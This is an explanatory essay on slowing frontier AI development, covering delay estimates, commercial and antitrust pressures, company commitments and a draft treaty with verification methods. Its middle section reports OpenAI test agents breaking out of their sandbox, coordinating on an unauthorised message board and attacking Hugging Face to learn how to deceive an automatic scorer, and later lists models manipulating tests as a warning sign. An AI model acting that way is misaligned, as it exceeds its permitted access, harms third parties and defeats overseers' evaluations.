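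Other measures have a larger effect because they apply repeatedly or slow the research itself. One is a waiting period, during which a company may not use a newly trained model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait for every new model would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Using the same simulation, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

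The 14-day wait causes a total delay of more than 14 days, because each model starts helping with research late, which makes its successor late too, and these delays add up over several generations. But researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so the total stays small compared with the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

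Limiting the computing power used for research would cause a longer delay. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. Companies could use the freed chips to serve customers or do safety research.

All these estimates depend on the AI Futures Project's view of how research works. In *AI Takeoff*, the blogger ronbodkin (2026) built a similar model in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a promising result will be useful in practice. That one change moved the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. The estimated effect of a delay is probably less sensitive to such assumptions than the arrival date is, because the same error appears in the simulations with and without the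 delay. But if progress depends more on large training runs than the forecasters assume, delaying one run by six weeks would have a larger effect.

A short effective delay can still be useful. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. If it succeeds, the next model could be safer even though dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. Some safety gains need no delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that gets computing power for safety by reducing what it uses to serve customers, instead of what it uses for capability research. In a scenario with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, this reduces the risk to 51 percent without postponing any advance.

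### Spending a lead

A developer that is ahead can slow down until its closest rival catches up. Bostrom calls this "burning" a lead and considers it one of the more attractive kinds of pause, because it needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent. But the pause can't delay development by more than the length of the lead unless the rival slows down too.

Suppose two developers normally progress at the same speed and one is seven months ahead. If the leader stops, its rival catches up in seven months. If it continues at half speed, its rival catches up in 14 months, by which time the leader is seven months behind its original schedule. The total delay is the same either way, so the leader's main choice is when to use it. If delay is worth more later, the leader should save most of its lead for the end.

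The United States may be able to slow down for longer than the seven-month gap between Chinese and American models suggests. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and less advanced methods to steal.

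Whether a year would be enough depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's main scenario, keeping the monthly risk below about 1 percent requires safety research to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous. At the productivity Gan assumes, this would take at least 17 months, even with every chip devoted to it. A year's delay would extend development from 18 months to 30, so the company could not meet the limit if safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. In practice, the research would have to be more productive than that, because the company also needs chips to build the system. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a government could use up its whole lead and still not make the system safe.

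In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a research lead of a few months. As AI takes over more of the work of human researchers, progress would depend more on computing power, so the United States could slow down and later pull ahead again. If quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, nine times as much would triple it. But several American companies share that computing power. If three of them had equal shares and worked separately, while China pooled all its chips in one project, each American company would have three times China's computing power and do research only about 1.7 times as fast. The advantage would also shrink if export controls failed.

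A single company has much less room to slow down. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why he considers six weeks "very substantial". If the effective delay is only two or three days, however, Anthropic has given up very little of its position. A company that fell several months behind would probably lose its place at the front without delaying superintelligence much. American companies can use the country's lead over China to delay superintelligence only if they all slow down together.

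## Commercial competition and the companies' attempts to slow down

The leading American companies compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, so each has reasons to keep going at full speed even if its leaders think the whole industry should slow down. In 2026 the heads of several companies said publicly that it should, and a few took steps of their own.

### How profit sets the pace

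Customers want the best model, and many can switch to it in minutes. At the doubling time METR reported in November, a company six weeks behind competes against models that can handle tasks about 30 percent longer than its own models can. If it loses sales, it has less money for the next round of training.

A company also needs strong models to keep its staff. Researchers want good tools and plenty of chips, and companies pay them partly in shares, which lose value if the company falls behind. But some researchers care more about safety. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic shortly before Amodei's September essay and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

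Investors expect enormous growth, and the companies are spending accordingly. Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Together that is up to about $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

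Debt makes waiting expensive. Suppose a company borrows $50 billion at 6 percent to buy chips that will be useful for five years. Interest and depreciation come to about $13 billion a year, or $1.5 billion every six weeks, whether or not the chips earn anything. If the company postpones a training run, it can use the chips to serve customers in the meantime, at least while customers will buy all the computing power on offer. If it finishes a model and then does not sell it, it earns nothing on the money it spent on training. Lenders therefore have more reason to object to a delayed release than to a limit on research, even though a limit on research would do more to delay superintelligence.

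### The autumn fall in AI shares

By July 2026 roughly 40 percent of the American stock market depended on hopes for AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the autumn those hopes weakened. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent on November 5, and the main index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

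Falling share prices could slow the race by making it harder for companies to raise money. Lenders would charge more interest, new shares would raise less, and companies would cancel the data centres they could least afford. Existing chips would keep working, so the effect on research would build up over years. Suppose, as in the overhang example, that quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research. If a shortage of money made computing power double each year instead of quadruple, superintelligence would arrive about two months late if it had been one year away, and more than two years late if it had been four years away.

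The fall could also make the race more dangerous. A company with nervous lenders needs revenue soon, so it may release a model early or cut research that earns nothing, including safety research. Trouble could spread quickly through AI financing, which the Bank of England considers "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's own chips. If superintelligence is only a year away, this haste probably matters more than the data centres that companies would no longer build.

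### Why no company wants to slow down alone

A company that pauses alone loses its competitive position and does little to delay superintelligence. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, AI policy researcher Felstead (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is".

The best-known earlier appeal came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

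### The calls to slow down in 2026

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reports. It disclosed that its AI, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of its code. It also said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI learned only about a week later that its agents were responsible, after Hugging Face had announced the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

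Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the incident led the company to pause some of its work, but reports differ on what it paused. Axios says it paused model training, The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* says it paused testing, and Semafor says it paused only the training of the model involved. These pauses would affect the pace of research very differently, and outsiders could not easily tell which had happened.

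The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement says that companies may be close to automating AI research and that competition discourages any of them from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on technical methods and institutions that could slow automated AI research across the whole industry, but it does not call for a slowdown yet.

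They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed with his chief scientist and argued that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions".

On August 26, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It found that about 700 agents had taken part, not one or two as earlier accounts had suggested, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Around 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages on a message board they had improvised without permission. The agents already had a way to produce answers to the test, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

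The investigators had unusual access, including about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. But OpenAI asked them to study only July 7 to 13, although the events leading up to the attack had begun in May. OpenAI covered the longer period in its own report and admitted that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

On September 12 Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, when it began helping to build its successors, and because a more capable swarm with the same faults as OpenAI's could cause catastrophic damage within six to 12 months. He proposed that each company first give outside evaluators roughly the same access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The last step would be coordination with authoritarian governments.

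*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that rival leaders endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose companies include SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that frontier development needed to be paced, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the opposite advice, "Run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the competing companies, so it gains from the race regardless of who wins.

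On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

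Amodei published his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), on November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. He proposed a law requiring companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also control the pace of frontier AI development more generally and set a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, of the kind the AI Futures Project modelled.

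Anthropic also announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until its protections against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

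OpenAI supports a slowdown in principle but has made less specific promises. Altman told employees in September that the company was considering one, just after it postponed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards. He also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Yet that month OpenAI repeated its aim of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman wants companies to slow down in a way that does not feel like "collusion among the frontier labs". Laws against collusion could be an obstacle to a coordinated slowdown.

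### Why competition law hinders a joint slowdown

American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against their harms, but they normally rule agreements to limit output illegal, whatever their purpose. In a joint pause, competitors would agree to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could treat it like an agreement by oil companies to pump less oil.

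Safety may be a poor defence in an antitrust case. Felstead cites a case in which engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of competition law. A court might see catastrophic risks from AI differently, but the companies would first face years of litigation and possibly triple damages.

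Competition law lets a company slow down on its own. An agreement between companies to slow down becomes legally riskier as it becomes more effective, because promises, inspections and penalties for cheating are all evidence that the companies have agreed to limit output. The companies could instead sign separate contracts with the same auditor, which would tell each one when to pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed safety test could still stop another company's work.

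The public endorsements in September soon led to a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers (Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The plaintiffs would have to show more than that the companies hold similar opinions, because companies may generally lobby the government together, and one may follow another's example without any agreement.

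AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

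The companies may need less than they have asked for. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether courts can already tell narrow, genuine safety cooperation from collusion. The case for relying on existing law is more convincing for sharing test results than for agreeing to develop AI more slowly.

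A law requiring every company to slow down would remove most of the problem, because companies that obey a law are not colluding. But legislation takes time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

### What the commitments require

Most of the 2026 commitments depend on the companies' willingness to keep them.

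| Commitment | Required by law? | Needs rivals to join? | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No | No | METR staff, who publish their findings |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | No | No | Evaluators with inside access |
| Anthropic's pause on general releases | No | No | Anyone, because releases are public |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | No | Evaluators with inside access |
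| Shared limits for companies in democracies | Not yet | Yes | Evaluators at every company |
| White House accord | No | No | Auditors and the companies' own boards |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes | No | State officials |

Anthropic's three November measures do not formally depend on what rivals do, but the company can drop any of them if a rival pulls ahead. It also decides which new models advance the frontier and so need a 14-day wait, and it decides when its misuse protections are good enough to resume releases. The release pause is the easiest measure to check, but it does little to slow research inside the company.

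The embedded evaluators may prove more important than any of the delays. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says each has an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

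This access could make a joint slowdown easier to maintain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy can ruin an otherwise stable slowdown because a firm can race unseen, and evaluators inside every company would give it less time to do so. Amodei compares these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but the supervisors' agency can order a bank to change course, while METR can only report what it finds. Redactions also kept outsiders from seeing most of the evidence behind METR's October assessment of Anthropic.

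State laws have more force. In September, the sponsors of three of them called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026)). California's law, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not limit the speed of development. If a company included a waiting period in its framework, ignoring it could violate the law, but the company could change the framework by publishing the new version with its reasons.

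### Whether the companies mean it

Some critics see the calls for a slowdown as regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic in September to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, people would know the calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic has since slowed down voluntarily, though on a small scale.

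The suspicion is more reasonable for some proposals than for others. If mandatory testing cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on testing, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40 percent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) makes the same point about certification, noting that the largest companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to manage it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* objects especially to giving the government power to block releases, because that power could keep out open models that compete with Anthropic's.

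A waiting period, by contrast, falls on the companies with the most capable new models and lets those behind them catch up, so it is a poor way to protect a leader. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture by saying that everything depends on what the regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. His proposals include rules that could protect leading companies as well as rules that would slow them down, so neither he nor his critics are right about all of them.

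Other critics accept that Anthropic is sincere but think it is doing far too little. Lifland estimates that even a 60- to 90-day wait would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by only about three and a half to five months. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

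Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. In his view, it would delay great benefits and let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also thinks careful companies can make the risks very small. Lifland expects making them that small to take many years, and no measure from 2026 would provide that much time.

Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what to limit. Amodei prefers to block models that reach dangerous levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power companies use for research. A cap is easier to check because officials can count chips, while current science cannot settle disputes about whether a model is safe enough. But a cap would slow a safe project as much as a dangerous one.

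Amodei's broader defence is what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some people join because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Those companies usually become more interested in the practice. Amodei admits that this works best when Anthropic is ahead of its competitors, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

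Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad bargain. He thinks Anthropic's example also encourages others to race to superintelligence, and that even its best safety practices are inadequate. OpenAI announced its own evaluators about a month after Anthropic did, which is some evidence for Amodei's view, although the White House accord had also called for similar steps. There is less evidence that rivals will copy a practice that delays their next model.

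### How commercial and state motives feed each other

Companies that oppose limits can present their own interests as the nation's. In July, Nvidia's Huang defended open models, whose weights anyone can download, and persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" (Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026)). He argued that these models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. Open models also encourage more companies to buy chips, which Nvidia sells.

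Amodei uses China to argue for a limited slowdown. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, and he supports tighter controls on chip exports to preserve that lead. The two positions are consistent, but the controls also weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic could sincerely believe the argument and still profit from it, so the profit is little evidence for or against the argument.

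Governments, in turn, depend on the companies. America's lead over China comes largely from the capabilities of its private companies. Their success also supports household savings and tax revenue. Axios reports that a record one-third of American wealth is in shares tied to AI. A president who ordered a slowdown would risk causing a fall in the stock market and appearing to help China.

These interests could outlast the fear of China. Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on limits, American companies would still have bonds to repay. The Next Web reported in October that Bloomberg had counted $3 trillion in future spending by the five largest buyers. That total includes leases of up to 30 years, though some of it is unrelated to AI. The missile gap is a warning because the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles after its own intelligence had disproved the gap in 1961.

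Limits that let companies keep selling existing models would meet less resistance, because the companies could keep using the revenue to repay their debt. The debt would still be a problem if lenders had counted on revenue from new models that the limits prohibited.

### When investors, insurers and courts slow companies down

Investors do not always reward speed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced its delay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. This is weak evidence because it covers only one morning, and investors had little reason to object to a delay that had almost no effect on progress. But they might prefer a careful company if they expect a serious incident to lead to lawsuits or a government ban.

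Shareholders also have little direct control over Anthropic. Its founders and a special trust control almost all important decisions, as Fortune reported in October in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. This protects Amodei from shareholders who want more speed, but it also prevents worried shareholders from forcing the company to slow down.

Lenders have more reason than shareholders to be cautious. If a gamble succeeds, shareholders become richer and lenders receive only their interest, but if it ruins the company, both lose money. Lenders could demand safety audits before providing another $10 billion. But they are concerned with bankruptcy, and a company can avoid it for years while making steadily more dangerous AI.

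Insurers could discourage carelessness by charging more to cover it or refusing to cover it at all. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including Great American and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from company policies. Such exclusions put pressure mainly on businesses that use AI. Insurers also set prices using past losses, and there are none yet from which to price the risks of superintelligence.

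Liability makes companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Amodei opposes weakening it, and wants companies to remain liable even if they have obeyed every safety law. He and Mowshowitz agree that it is not enough by itself, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its owners would lose only $1 trillion, so they would have too little reason to prevent it. If a disaster ended civilisation, there would be no courts to hold the company liable.

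Governments can also remove these constraints if they want an industry badly enough. In the 1950s, private insurers would cover an American nuclear plant for only about $60 million, much less than the damage a serious accident could have caused. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the combined amount. A government that thought it was racing China to superintelligence could offer AI companies similar protection.

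## Agreements to limit development and how they would be verified

A law could make every American company slow down, but only until Chinese companies caught up, perhaps in about a year. Lifland and colleagues think an international agreement could delay superintelligence by years and possibly decades. To work, it must limit something that countries can check, and its members must discover cheating early enough to stop it.

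The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is a complete draft treaty of fifteen articles, and a shorter version appeared in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers have a long record of solving problems in controlling AI.

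### The draft treaty

The treaty limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. It measures computing power in units of the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Any other training with more than 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
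| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s together | Only at a declared, monitored site |
| Registering these chips | Within 120 days, with updates every 90 days |
| Moving AI chips | 14 days' notice, and approval |
| Inspections of suspected sites | Up to 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours |
| Leaving the treaty | 12 months' notice, after giving up or disabling the chips |

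The treaty would ban new models trained with as many operations as V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in 2024 using about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms keep making smaller training runs more powerful. Companies could keep selling their existing models.

The limit on chips supports the limit on training. Sixteen H100s, which sold for about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Breaking the ban with fewer chips would therefore be impractical. The coalition would also monitor chip factories and stop production at any factory it could not monitor. This is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines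 that print them. Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips, which would give them a reason to join.

The treaty's most controversial articles would ban or control research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Work on medical diagnosis or industrial robots could continue. To check compliance, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

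AI progress has already made part of this plan outdated. The treaty mainly controls training because, when the team drafted it in 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up AI research much. By October 2026, METR had found that AI assistance was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Governments could track 5,000 researchers and still miss ten people directing thousands of AI agents. According to the shorter version of the proposal, once models can do AI research, an agreement must also control how people use them, which requires much more invasive monitoring.

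### How inspectors would check

Verification starts with finding the chips. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs at least 70 megawatts, and satellites can detect its substations and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. For smaller sites, governments would rely on sales records, interviews and informants.

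| H100s at one site | Power for the chips | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kW | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | Year 2 |

If the coalition met these deadlines, it would find most smaller sites about when they could first break the limit. The largest sites could break it within hours, so inspectors would have to be there from the start. Smuggled chips are harder to trace because official sales records would not show where they went. According to the draft, smugglers had already brought an estimated 100,000 to one million H100s into China.

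Next, inspectors would rule out sites too small for a large training run. But developers are getting better at distributed training, in which several sites work on one model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Scher wrote earlier with Lisa Thiergart, warns that sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a banned run. It therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret buildings.

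Inspectors must then establish what the known chips are doing. In one method, similar to financial accounting, the operator records every job and inspectors check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned run. Training with 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 H100-hours, while a site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million hours a month. A banned run of that size would need about 4 percent of the month's chip-hours, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent.

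Inspectors could test the operator's records by repeating some of the jobs. If they picked 2 percent at random, and the operator had disguised a banned run as 200 ordinary jobs, they would have a 98 percent chance of repeating at least one of the disguised jobs. If the operator had disguised it as 20 larger jobs, the chance would be 33 percent. Inspectors could improve their chances by choosing large jobs more often. They would also need a data centre that both countries trusted to repeat the work without leaking it.

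Another method makes banned training physically difficult. Training usually requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's answers are short. Engineers could therefore link 128 chips with fast cables but allow only a slow connection to the rest of the building. This would require on-site inspectors but only minor changes to existing technology. However, some newer training methods spend much of their time generating text, so they look more like ordinary use. A slow connection also would not stop an existing model from designing better algorithms, because that work consists mostly of writing text and code.

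Chips could eventually prove where they are by answering signals from servers at known locations. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. However, a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location, and existing chips are probably not secure enough against a government. The draft cites an estimate that good versions of such controls would take two to five years to develop. Inspectors and cameras could be used immediately.

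Limits on improving algorithms are the hardest to verify. Algorithms need no electrical substation that inspectors could spot, and a researcher can memorize one and take it elsewhere. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows, but a country that had found a major improvement would have good reason not to use it in those runs.

### The 1963 dispute over inspections

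The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Early in 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that neither came from a technical expert.

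The number of inspections could matter. Suppose 50 suspicious tremors occurred in a year and ten were secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 50 percent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have an 81 percent chance. If only one tremor were a test, the chances would be 6 and 14 percent. Weapons designers usually need many tests, so they would repeatedly risk being caught.

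A country that secretly built superintelligence might need to succeed only once. If a country had 200 suspicious buildings and one of them was a secret data centre, the draft treaty's 20 annual inspections, if chosen at random, would have a 10 percent chance of finding it. Inspectors would therefore depend on spies and whistleblowers to tell them where to look.

The superpowers never agreed on a number of inspections. The treaty they signed later in 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which required inspections to verify. Both countries continued testing underground for nearly three decades. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if it limited large data centres but exempted research because it is hard to inspect.

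Inspections also gave each side a chance to spy on the other. Daley argues that this problem is worse for AI, because a record detailed enough to prove what a data centre did could also reveal how to train a better model. Better tools for analysing the records would catch more cheating but also expose more secrets, so the inspected country might offer less access.

### How long a breakout would take

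A country that trains a model slightly above the treaty's limit is still far from superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would need 10²⁸ operations with today's algorithms, and that computing power was the only obstacle. A secret site with 10,000 H100s would take 32 years to perform that many operations, which would leave plenty of time to find the site.

An open breakout would be much faster. A government that expelled the inspectors would need 117 days with a million H100s, or 12 days with ten million. Other countries would know at once, but they would have to agree on a response and disable the chips within that time. The draft treaty gives a country five days just to explain a suspected violation.

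Breakout could be this quick because the treaty allows countries to keep their chips. Scher and colleagues write that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this option to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and because they think strong monitoring and a willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough. That compromise is reasonable if the violator is a small country whose chips the United States and China could jointly disable, but much riskier if the violator is the United States or China.

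Better algorithms would also make secret breakouts faster. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after four years the secret site with 10,000 chips would need 144 days instead of 32 years.

### A pact of warning signs

A treaty this strict would require both governments to believe that superintelligence might kill everyone. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes a less demanding agreement. Wagman thinks the two countries need to agree only that neither wants to lose control of AI or suffer a catastrophic attack. They would choose warning signs in advance, and slow or pause particular kinds of development when those signs appeared.

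The signs could include AI doing much more AI research on its own, stronger attempts by models to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. Developers would have to slow down before a model reached the dangerous ability. Wagman considers this more realistic than a permanent limit on the speed of development.

Wagman accepts that verification will be imperfect and wants detection to be likely enough, and penalties severe enough, that compliance makes sense. A larger penalty can partly make up for a lower chance of detection, and vice versa. Suppose successful cheating is worth 100. If the chance of detection is 50 percent, a penalty above 100 would deter a country that weighed only the average result. The penalty would have to exceed 25 if the chance were 80 percent, and 400 if it were 20 percent. But no penalty works if the cheater finishes first and gains a decisive strategic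 advantage, so detection has to come before then.

A pact to pause development when warning signs appear would be easiest to agree on if those signs were far off, but some have arguably appeared already, including the attack on Hugging Face and the rapid rise in the research that OpenAI's agents complete alone. Negotiators might decide that these signs require a pause now, or they might set the thresholds higher to avoid one. With higher thresholds, the pact would not delay development yet, though it could still do so later.

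Daley describes an even more modest arrangement in which both countries declare every training run above a certain size and let a joint office monitor it. This would prevent surprises without requiring either country to slow down. The leading country would accept this only if it did not expect a small lead to become a permanent monopoly. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, suggests that Washington start with an emergency hotline and a shared definition of the threats that would justify slowing down.

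### Threatening to throttle China

None of these designs explains why China would agree to stop while it is behind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to seek a mutual slowdown and be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI if China refuses. The obvious way to do that would be to cut off more chips and rented computing power.

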